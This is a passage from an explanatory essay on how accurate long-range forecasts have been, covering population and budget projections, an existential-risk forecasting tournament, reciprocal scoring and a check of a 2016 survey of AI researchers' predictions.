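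Progress in the energy study was faster than projected, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that progress at long horizons was slower than the trend. A forecaster therefore cannot correct extrapolations by always adjusting them in the same direction.

### World population

The United Nations has published population projections for decades. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) describes the UN's standard *cohort-component* method, which starts from the number of people of each age and sex instead of simply extending the total. Demographers move everyone forward in time, subtract expected deaths, add expected births and adjust for migration. The method combines arithmetic, past trends and judgment about how birth and death rates will change.

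Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared a range of UN projections going back to 1968 with the latest estimates for 1970 to 2020. Most of the projected world totals were within 1% to 2%, and none was off by more than 5%. The 1968 projection for 1980 was 4.46 billion, and the actual figure was 4.44 billion. The results depend a little on which projections are included, since in 1973 the UN expected about 6.5 billion people in 2000, nearly 7% above the 6.09 billion it estimated in 2005.

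Even so, population projections have one of the best long-range records in any field. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found that the longest world projection it considered, made forty years earlier, was off by 4%.

A small percentage error in a projection of total population can mean a much larger percentage error in projected growth, because most of the population already exists when demographers make the projection. World population grew by about 1.7 billion between 1980 and 2000, so an error of 2% in the total for 2000 equals about 7% of that growth.

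A constant growth rate is a fair baseline. The world had about 3.55 billion people in 1968, and the population was growing by roughly 2% a year. Extending that rate gives 4.5 billion for 1980, about 1% too high, and 6.7 billion for 2000, about 9% too high. The UN's more elaborate method was little more accurate than this baseline over twelve years. Its advantage was larger over thirty years because the UN's demographers expected birth rates to fall, which a constant growth rate cannot account for.

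Projections of the world total are also more accurate than projections for individual regions, because regional errors partly cancel. Our World in Data explains that the UN often projected too many children and too few old people in Europe, because birth and death rates both fell further than it expected. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, some projections started from the wrong population because census records were poor. A ministry planning schools in one country therefore can't assume that its projection is accurate to 2%.

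For a long time, nobody could check whether demographers were appropriately confident in their forecasts. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, complained that producers of population forecasts rarely say how accurate they expect their forecasts to be. The UN published alternative scenarios without probabilities, but it has since adopted methods that produce them.

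Those probabilities have changed a lot. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) gives an 80% chance that world population will peak before 2100, up from around 30% in the UN's estimate ten years earlier. Birth rates in some of the most populous countries had fallen faster than expected. The 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak this century, while the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in the 2080s. Nobody can say yet which is closer. But the good record comes from projections of up to about fifty years, and much of the population of 2100 will be the children and grandchildren of people not yet born.

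### The US federal budget

Each year the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal taxes, spending and debt about ten years ahead. Its projections have been much less accurate than the UN's, and people who check them disagree even about whether they tend to be too high or too low.

CBO (2024) evaluated the deficit and debt projections it had made from 1984 to 2023 and found that they were less accurate at longer range and tended to be too high. Kardashyan and Crewe compared CBO's ten-year deficit forecasts with actual deficits from 1976 to 2022 and found instead that the forecasts were almost always too low.

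Different definitions of the forecast probably explain most of this. CBO projects what will happen if current laws generally stay the same. Before it checks a projection's accuracy, it adds the estimated effects of laws that Congress passed later, as it did in CBO (2025) for the 2024 budget. That is a fair test of its economists, who are not trying to predict Congress, but it leaves out one of the main reasons the debt grows. Anyone who wants to know how large the debt will be needs the unadjusted record. In early 2001, for example, CBO projected years of surpluses. Tax cuts, wars and two recessions followed, and the government has run a deficit every year since 2002.

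No Labels' *The Debt Is Headed to Record Levels. That's the Good News* reports that, for the years 2000 to 2025, CBO's projections of debt as a share of GDP were off by about 8 percentage points on average in the first five years and by roughly 30 points beyond that. No Labels is an advocacy group that wants lower deficits, and it calculated the figures itself. The figures are also less reliable than a 25-year record might seem, because that span contains only two ten-year periods that don't overlap, and the financial crisis and the pandemic affected many of the projections at once.

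CBO's own scoring shows that its errors grow the further ahead it projects, even after the adjustment for new laws. According to CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, it overestimated revenue by an average of 1.2% for the *budget year*, which usually begins a few months after the projection, and by 5.6% for the sixth year. Overestimates and underestimates offset each other in these averages. The past average error for budget-year revenue is 6% when the direction of the errors is ignored, according to CBO (2026).

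The deficit is harder to project than either taxes or spending because it is the gap between two large numbers. Suppose a government is projected to take in $5.0 trillion and spend $7.0 trillion. If revenue is 5% lower and spending 3% higher, the deficit will be $2.46 trillion instead of $2.0 trillion, an error of 23%. Each year's error stays in the debt, and the government pays interest on it.

### How trends break

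A trend forecast can fail because the slope changes. The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell for decades until about 1980, then started to rise. In the example of the $37 product, if the yearly fall in cost slowed from 10% to 3% right after the forecast, the cost ten years later would be about twice the forecast, a larger error than the typical factor of 1.6.

Policy can also change abruptly. CBO's figures imply that in June 2024 it expected about $77 billion in customs duties for the 2025 budget year. The government then raised tariffs, which no statistical analysis of past customs revenue would have predicted, and collected $195 billion.

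Other trends run into a ceiling or a floor. Suppose 1% of households own a new device and the number of owners doubles every year. The table compares continued doubling with an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%:

| Year | Continued doubling | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% |

Up to year 3 the two differ by at most about half a percentage point, which a household survey would probably not detect. Someone who extended the doubling to year 7 would predict that 128% of households own one.

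A good fit to past data doesn't show whether a trend is about to end, because data from before a change contain no information about it unless its cause was already having an effect. A good fit can even mislead. Forecasters estimate σ from how closely the data follow the line, so a closer fit gives a narrower error range even when the trend is about to end.

Farmer and Lafond's own paper includes a trend that seems to have failed in this way. In an appendix, they extended the growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar power is still far below that. They gave this projection no error range and warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. The International Energy Agency's scenario at the time, though meant to favour renewables, had solar panels providing only 16% of electricity in 2050, which now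 looks too low.

The best protection against breaks in a trend is to measure forecast errors across many other trends. Farmer and Lafond's 53 series include several clear changes of slope, which count in the measured errors, so the error range makes some allowance for breaks that a forecaster could not foresee in any one series. This works only if breaks are about as common in the future as they were in the past. The technologies Farmer and Lafond dropped may also have had more breaks than the ones they kept.

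### When judgment can add something

People often know things that a cost series does not contain. A typical coal plant turns about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity. Even doubling that share would only halve the fuel cost per unit of electricity, whereas solar panels have typically halved in cost in about seven and a half years. An engineer can therefore rule out a long exponential fall in the cost of coal power without any statistics. Demographers who expected birth rates to fall used the same sort of outside knowledge.

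Predicting *when* a trend will end is much harder. When a shortage of polysilicon, the material in most solar panels, raised solar prices in early 2021, Gambhir reasonably warned that prices might be approaching a floor. But *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 dataset paper, reports that many projections had been too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. A forecaster who sees a possible limit should usually widen the range first, and move the central forecast only if she can say what the limit is and roughly where it lies.

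Choosing the model also takes judgment. *The structure of technological learning* looked at electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. Analysts can assume that manufacturers everywhere learn from each other's production, or that each region or type of machine learns separately. Both assumptions are defensible, but they can lead to very different cost projections, even if the cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of production.

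Judgment matters most for new technologies, which have little or no trend to extend. It may work better when researchers ask experts about the technology instead of its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation must be tailored to its site. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. The method classes mass-produced solar panels as improving quickly and large plants built to order as improving slowly.

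When Sievert and colleagues checked the method against past costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. Wide ranges make overlap more likely, and the costs of all three technologies were already known. No one has yet shown that the method works for technologies whose costs are still unknown.

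## Whether a good short-range record tells whose long-range forecasts to trust

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked until then, so people judge forecasters by their existing records. A common argument is that someone who forecasts well over months should also be trusted over decades. This argument often comes up in discussions of AI, because superforecasters think AI is much less likely to cause human extinction than specialists do. The argument holds only if whatever makes a person accurate over months still helps over decades.

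### What could carry over, and what might not

Some of the superforecasters' good habits, such as starting from base rates, depend little on the subject of a question. A forecaster who has learned not to give every plausible story a 40% chance can apply that lesson to a twenty-year question. The arithmetic of cumulative risk is also the same for coups as for earthquakes.

Even calibration may not carry over completely from short-range to long-range questions. PredictionBook users overestimated how often events would happen, and more so at longer horizons, so someone who learned to correct this bias on short questions would have corrected too little on long ones. Base rates also require past cases. Historians can count past border changes, but there are no earlier arrivals of machines that do every job better than people, so the forecaster has to pick a comparison, such as the steam engine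 or the evolution of humans. That choice largely determines the forecast.

Other strengths probably matter less at long range. Reading the central bank's minutes and noticing news early help a lot in forecasting next month's interest rate, but not the rate in 2046. Long-range forecasts depend more on understanding what drives a process and judging when a trend will break, which short-range questions hardly test. If a trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year, about 40% of ten-year questions will include a break, compared with about 1.3% of three-month questions. A forecaster who never sees breaks coming could therefore have an excellent record over months and still do badly over decades.

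In Tetlock's nuclear proliferation questions, the experts led on both five-year and twenty-five-year forecasts. That suggests skill can last, but their advantage probably came from knowing the subject rather than from a general talent for forecasting. To test for general talent, researchers need the same people to answer short-range and long-range questions on many subjects, and must then wait years for the long-range outcomes.

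### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute began such a study in 2022. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in a tournament with 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2050 or 2100. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She probably swapped the two numbers, since the post's tables include answers from 88 superforecasters.

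Over the tournament's four stages, participants made forecasts individually, then refined their forecasts and reasons in teams. Each team summarised its members' main arguments. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. For forecasts about dates after 2030, it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

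The organisers hoped that specialists' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce agreed estimates, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account. Few people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the overall medians in this table, and Hadshar gives those for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
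|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000. The figures for AI come from the roughly 30 AI specialists who answered.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons for the lack of agreement. One recalled that the team was about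 a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Another doubted that comment threads could settle such a complicated question.

The experts were not typical of their fields. According to readers who quote the 2023 report, about 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and the experts who stayed for the four months may have been more worried about extinction than those who left.

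### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put it near the 3rd percentile.

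Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than either predicting "no change" or extrapolating the trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving variables or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored both baselines. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than "no change", but they did not beat the extrapolated trend.

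AI progress surprised both groups. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
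| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but how strong this evidence is depends on whether the results are independent. If they are, the ratios between the two columns can be multiplied, and the experts would have given the combined outcome about 65 times the probability that superforecasters did. If all four results came from one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the ratio is only between two and four. The lower range is probably closer, since the same advances helped with all the tests.

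Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

The superforecasters came closer here, though they still overestimated carbon capture 32-fold. In every row of both tables, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. That made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, so their lead on AI could reflect general optimism about technology as well as a better understanding of AI. Different experts answered for the two fields, but specialists in any technology may tend to be optimistic about it.

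Thirty-eight questions is also a small number for measuring skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by a former member of the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. The tournament therefore shows only that the superforecasters had no large advantage over experts on these subjects, not that the two groups are equally skilled. People who prefer the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk might have expected a large advantage.

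### What a correlation near zero means

The institute also checked whether participants with better scores on the 38 questions had different views about risks by 2100. It found no statistically significant correlation for any of the risks, and all the correlations were close to zero.

The results do not show that the most accurate participants gave lower estimates of AI risk than the rest, as one would expect if superforecasters' low estimates came from greater general skill. The results do not support the worried experts either.

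A weak relationship could still exist, because an unreliable measure of skill hides one. In general,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk estimates)

where reliability is the share of the differences between people that would reappear if researchers measured them again. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the accuracy scores and 0.8 for the risk estimates. The expected correlation is then only 0.17. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce anything up to 0.15 in either direction.

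The risk estimates may be unreliable too. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the format probably mattered less to the participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views, but nobody had tested this.

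A correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates can also miss a real advantage, because it shows only whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower numbers. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. Four accurate forecasters all say 5%, while four inaccurate ones say 1%, 1%, 9% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy and estimates are uncorrelated, even though each accurate forecaster gave a better estimate than any of the inaccurate ones.

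Nobody can yet calculate whether people who were accurate on questions resolved by 2025 will also be accurate about 2100. The institute could measure only how accuracy now relates to beliefs about later. Even the short-range questions may have been unable to separate the people most worried about AI from the least worried. The 2023 report describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between these two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give the same forecast for 2024, the outcome cannot show which of them is the better forecaster, however much they disagree about 2100.

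Long-range answers seem to depend on something besides knowledge of the subject. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some people may understand all these dangers better than others, but it could equally be that some are more inclined to worry. Either way, we would learn little about that trait from a forecaster's record on AI benchmarks.

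Anyone relying on short-range records also has to decide which record to use. A reader of the announcement noticed that Metaculus and a group called Samotsvety had both done unusually well in a yearly forecasting contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and that both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median, although the wording may differ. The reader warned that a handful of examples proves little, but they are enough to show that forecasters with good short-range records can disagree about long-range risks.

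### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to motivate careful long-range forecasts without waiting for outcomes. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two independent groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question well, the best strategy is to do the same research and report what it suggests.

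Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can go wrong if they expect each other to make little effort. If three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match, they could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million. But they could also all answer zero without doing any work, and nobody would gain by being the only one to answer differently.

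Karger and colleagues show that the lazy outcome disappears if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the research, and expects careful research to lead everyone to the same number. The others then have to do the research to match that person's forecast. The second condition is hard to meet on the questions where people most want to use the method. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were still far apart after four months of research and argument.

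Their model also shows how the reward can distort an answer. Each forecaster cares to some degree α about being right, and the organisers add a reward of strength π for being close to the others' average. Her best answer is then a weighted average:

forecast = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) / (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 6% and expects the others to average 2%. If the reward for matching them counts three times as much as her wish to be right, she will say 3%. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone receives unbiased information, which would give her no reason to expect the others to differ from her. That assumption is reasonable among people with similar information, but an AI specialist in 2022 could guess that superforecasters would give lower numbers than hers.

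Another weakness they discuss is that a forecaster with information that others lack may leave it out, because using it would move her forecast away from theirs. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a separate 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But one discovery will not move a team's median unless the person who makes it persuades teammates. Friends on different teams could also agree on their answers, so the organisers have to keep membership anonymous.

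### Testing reciprocal scoring on short questions

To see whether the method works in practice, Karger and colleagues recruited people online in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities about three and a half weeks ahead, including COVID cases, oil prices and temperatures. They kept 1,284 participants after exclusions and assigned them at random to three groups. In each group, five people could win $100. In one they had to come closest to the actual outcomes, in another to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and in the third the organisers would simply draw names. Participants gave a middle estimate for each quantity and a range around it. The table shows the median error in each group, on a scale where lower numbers are better:

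| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as rewarding accuracy directly on the middle estimate, the main measure, and both beat random prizes. It did worse than rewarding accuracy directly on the whole range, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. This second result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance between the outcome and each of five points in the range. Forecasters could expect a better score by putting all five points at their best guess, so a worse score may only mean that people gave wider, more honest ranges.

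*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) raises the more serious objection that this experiment tested something closer to *proxy scoring*, in which a trusted forecast stands in for the outcome, than to true reciprocal scoring, in which both groups earn rewards only for matching each other. The superforecasters were competing to match real outcomes, and participants had to predict the superforecasters' forecasts. The experiment also covered less than four weeks. Participants worked as hard to match superforecasters as others did to match outcomes, and that may also hold for longer-range questions, but the experiment did not test whether the resulting forecasts for 2100 would be accurate.

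Other research supports using predictions of others' beliefs to identify skilled people. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups, or even individuals, chosen for making such predictions well, later came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. But a person can be good at predicting others for reasons unrelated to the subject. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts. These scores measure how well someone predicts others' forecasts, and superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, not experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

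The people with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts in the top fifth, of whom there were only five, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. These figures are weak evidence that the risk is low, because someone who holds an unusual view and assumes that others share it will get a poor reciprocal score even if the view is correct. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the most worried participants did overestimate how worried others were.

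### Early milestones and conditional questions

Another way to learn sooner is to find near-term events to which the two sides assign different probabilities. Suppose people who fear some disaster by 2100 give a 60% chance to a milestone by 2030, and people who don't fear it give 20%. If the milestone happens, the odds that the first group understands the process better should triple, and if it doesn't, those odds should halve.

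Few milestones are this informative. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds that the experts are right, rather than the superforecasters, by nine, but a "no" would reduce those odds by only about 8%. Because both groups think "no" is much more likely, questions like this will usually do little to settle the disagreement.

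A milestone also has to be relevant to what people disagree about. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants for the risk of extinction by 2100 *if* AGI arrives by 2070. With that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if fast progress persuaded everyone that AGI was coming. It is about what such systems would do and whether people could control them, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about either.

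Conditional questions can also mislead anyone who wants to know what a policy would achieve. Karger, Monrad and colleagues use mask mandates as an example. Suppose severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely, and that without a mandate a severe one would kill 100,000 people and a mild one 20,000. A mandate cuts deaths by a fifth, but governments impose one in 80% of severe outbreaks and only 20% of mild ones. A perfect forecaster would predict 67,200 deaths with a mandate and 36,000 without one. Someone who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that masks nearly double deaths.

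One proposed way to isolate a policy's effect is to ask what would happen if a government imposed it immediately, whatever the state of the outbreak. Nobody can score the answer, because nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy. Karger and colleagues therefore used reciprocal scoring when they had superforecasters rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID deaths. Question writers often have to choose between isolating the effect and asking a question that will resolve.

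Organisers can also try to identify good forecasters faster. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that anyone with enough resources start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. The *Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes one hour, and its developers report that it explains 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) proposes a scoring method that is also meant to find good forecasters sooner. All of these methods could save months of testing, but organisers would still need to check whether people who are skilled over months are also skilled over decades.

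The institute plans to make that check by comparing its own participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes the cost of hydrogen, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and labour force participation in rich countries. Those results will show whether the people who did well after two or three years also did well after eight, which is still short of ten. This would be the first direct test of this kind on such a wide range of subjects. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that better methods may help only with planning one to five years ahead, but argue that this would still save many lives.

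### Paying people to be right decades from now

The simplest incentive is a prize paid when the outcome is known. But at an interest rate of 4%, $100 paid in 2050 is worth only about $39 in 2026, and forecasters have to trust that the organisers will still exist and have the money.

Long-dated prediction markets tie up traders' money in the same way, and this distorts the prices of likelier events as well as very unlikely ones. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in ten years costs 30 cents, and a well-informed trader thinks the true chance is 40%. She expects to gain a third of her stake, but that is only about 2.9% a year, less than a safe investment paying 4%. She has no reason to buy, so the price can stay ten points too low.

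A market could fix much of this by paying interest on traders' stakes. The trader would then earn her 4% plus the expected gain from her better forecast. She would still risk the market closing before the contract settles, and she might need the money sooner.

Paying interest on traders' stakes cannot make a market on human extinction reliable. A trader who correctly buys "yes" will not be alive to collect, so only people betting on survival can profit, and they will push the price towards zero whatever they believe.

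## AI forecasts made years ago that can now be checked

A 2016 survey is the closest thing to a ten-year test of AI forecasting. Between 3 May and 28 June of that year, researchers from Oxford, Yale and the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning specialists when AI systems would be able to do various tasks. For some questions, the specialists estimated the probability that AI would be able to do a task within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

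For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The forecasters were therefore chosen before anyone knew who would be right, which is rare among old predictions. Respondents had fewer citations than a sample of non-respondents and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). This may not have skewed the forecasts much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected human-level AI.

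### What the survey asked

The questionnaire covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and each respondent saw four chosen at random. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some respondents gave the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

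In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), two forms of the same question produced different answers about when AI could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40. The chance of this happening within ten years was typically even for people who gave dates, but 27.5% for people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues averaged the results from the two forms because nobody knew which was more accurate.

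Wording mattered even more for human-level AI. The survey defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 45 years. When the researchers asked about automating every *occupation*, the time until a 50% chance rose to 122 years. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first.

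### A grading after six and a half years

Levermore (2023) graded the 32 tasks in February 2023, using only the answers from experts who had given dates. He checked how many tasks they had expected to become feasible within five and a half years, which allowed for the up to a year a laboratory might need to do a feasible task. He judged that ten had been achieved, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

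The experts' Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, so the experts did only slightly better than the base rate. However, Levermore's scoring method put them at a disadvantage. If they gave a task a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten, he still counted this as only 10% at five and a half years.

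He also tested whether different dates would have scored better. The experts would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take less time by the same factor. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first. However, he shuffled them only once, so luck could have affected that score.

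The experts had given AI at least an even chance of achieving eight of the tasks by then, and it had achieved four: sorting images into new categories, sorting long lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. It had not achieved the other four, which were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

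Many of his verdicts were close calls. Readers persuaded him to change two of them, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He marked the school essay task as a failure. In a LessWrong discussion of the grading, someone cited a teacher who had given two history essays by ChatGPT marks of 9 out of 20 or lower.

Another problem is that laboratories may not build everything they could. The survey asked what would be feasible, so the lack of a champion Angry Birds AI does not prove that nobody could have built one.

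### The ten-year answers

This table gives the typical probability from people asked about ten years, and the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%. The last column is an informal comparison with public results, not a published grading:

| Task | Chance within ten years | Even chance by | Achieved by February 2023 (Levermore) | Achieved by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 90% | 2019 | No | Unclear |
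| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using video of the screen | 70% | 2022 | No | Not shown |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 65% | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person without training | 50% | 2024 | No | Yes |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 50% | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
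| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 2025 | No | Depends on "all" |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | 2027 | No | Unclear |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 25% | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 5% | 2050 | No | Yes |

The Putnam forecast was the least accurate. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. Even if DeepSeek graded its own model generously, the combined forecast was about 24 years too late.

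StarCraft shows the opposite error. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, but it did not win half its games against the very best, and it received data from the game as well as an image. DeepMind then moved on to other work. Judging the Atari forecast depends on how literally one reads the question. In 2020 a DeepMind system beat a human benchmark on the 57 games researchers normally use, but Atari's console had hundreds.

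The typical ten-year probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to about 13 expected successes. Levermore's ten successes plus translation, the essay and the Putnam contest also make 13, and a fresh grading would probably add more. So the experts' total was reasonable or somewhat low.

The experts were much worse at predicting *which* tasks would be feasible. With those 13 successes, their ten-year probabilities have a Brier score of about 0.246. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and the base-rate rule 0.241. With only Levermore's ten successes, the experts would have scored 0.202 and the base-rate rule 0.215. Changing one or two verdicts can therefore change whether the experts beat that rule, but no plausible set of verdicts would make them look very skilled at ten years.

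A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* pointed out that experts in a later survey of the same kind had placed several tasks about five years away, and that ChatGPT did them within months. The reader suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. That seems too strong, since the group foresaw much of the progress in speech and images, but surveying experts can work in one period and fail in the next.

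Survey respondents also estimated the chance that machines could do certain jobs better and more cheaply than people within ten years. The typical estimate was 50% for truck drivers, 30% for shop assistants, 5% for surgeons and 0% for AI researchers. Driverless trucks now carry freight on a few American routes, but people still drive nearly all trucks. The forecasts were about what machines could do, which is harder to settle than whether they have replaced anyone.

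The median answer in the survey was a 1% chance of human-level AI within ten years. The average of all respondents' probabilities was higher, reaching 10% after nine years, because a minority expected it soon. Human-level AI, as the survey defined it, has not arrived, and this slightly favours the lower figure.

### Earlier predictions of human-level AI

People had been predicting human-level AI for decades before that survey. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

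About a third of these predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, which fits the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The researchers found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

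Armstrong and Sotala have agreed that their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was wrong. They had reported that 34% of expert and 39% of non-expert predictions fell in the 16–25 year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a *prediction* relied on expert authority, so some people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

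Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but this is not evidence that any of them is more accurate. People who think human-level AI is near are more likely to make it their career, so AGI researchers would probably give early dates whether or not they know more. Each group is also small.

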